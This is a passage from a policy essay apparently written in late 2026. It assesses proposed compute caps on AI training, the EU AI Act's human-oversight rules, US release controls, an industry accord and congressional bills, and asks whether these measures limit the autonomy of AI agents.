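When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest models have probably passed that since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that the largest training runs grow about four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a developer would have passed the cap around January 2026 and reached about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December. This is a projection because developers seldom publish their totals. Still, growth would have had to slow sharply to keep every model below the cap.

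The cap was meant to stop models that didn't yet exist. Imposed now at its original level, it would probably take away models that people already use, and the owners of those models would fight it much harder than companies that had not yet built one. Governments could raise the cap, as the plan allows, but a given cap gets weaker with each year of delay. Keep the Future Human cites research that found the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the computation needed by the most advanced models fell as fast, a result that took 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 would take only about 2 × 10²⁶ now.

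Cheaper chips would also make regulation harder. Aguirre would require companies to report on systems that run above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which took about $5 million of Nvidia's newest chips in early 2025. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, the same speed would cost about $840,000 after five years. Many more organizations could then afford it, and the regulator would have to oversee more than a handful of companies.

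The limit on computing speed would give companies little reason to keep human reviewers. Suppose a model performs two trillion operations for each token, and a company runs 10,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Together they use 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 1% of the limit. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent superintelligence, and they might help do that. He relies on liability and licensing to discourage ordinary agents.

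### Gates that exist in late 2026

Governments have begun to create gatekeepers for AI, but most of them control when a company may release a model, not how much the model may do on its own.

The main exception is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, must design them so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The article does not require a person to approve every decision. Its strictest part covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk list.

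These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has separate rules for the largest general models, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold at which Aguirre would start requiring reports. Aguirre objects that the Act restricts the use of dangerous AI in Europe but doesn't prevent anyone from developing it, and that it exempts the military.

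In the United States, an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

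This gatekeeper can clearly refuse, and many of the industries in the comparison table never faced one that could. But in early November the administration was still declining to release information about the framework, according to The Information. EASA told manufacturers that a smaller crew had to be as safe as the current one, so they knew what to prove. AI developers have no comparable public test, and as far as is known, the framework does not distinguish between a model that acts alone and one that advises a person.

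The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover how people supervise agents inside the companies, but the commitments don't require a person to approve anything an agent does.

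Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with a proposed delay | Autonomy, in high-risk uses |
| US access before release | Voluntary | Release |
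| US export controls on models | Used against Anthropic in June | Release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Neither directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release, through approval in advance |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release and the growth of capabilities, and autonomy indirectly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Aguirre's plan. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. A model that only gives advice has far fewer chances to take such actions, so the liability would raise the harm share more for agents than for tools. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see, before a model is sold, how much it does without approval. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January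 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.
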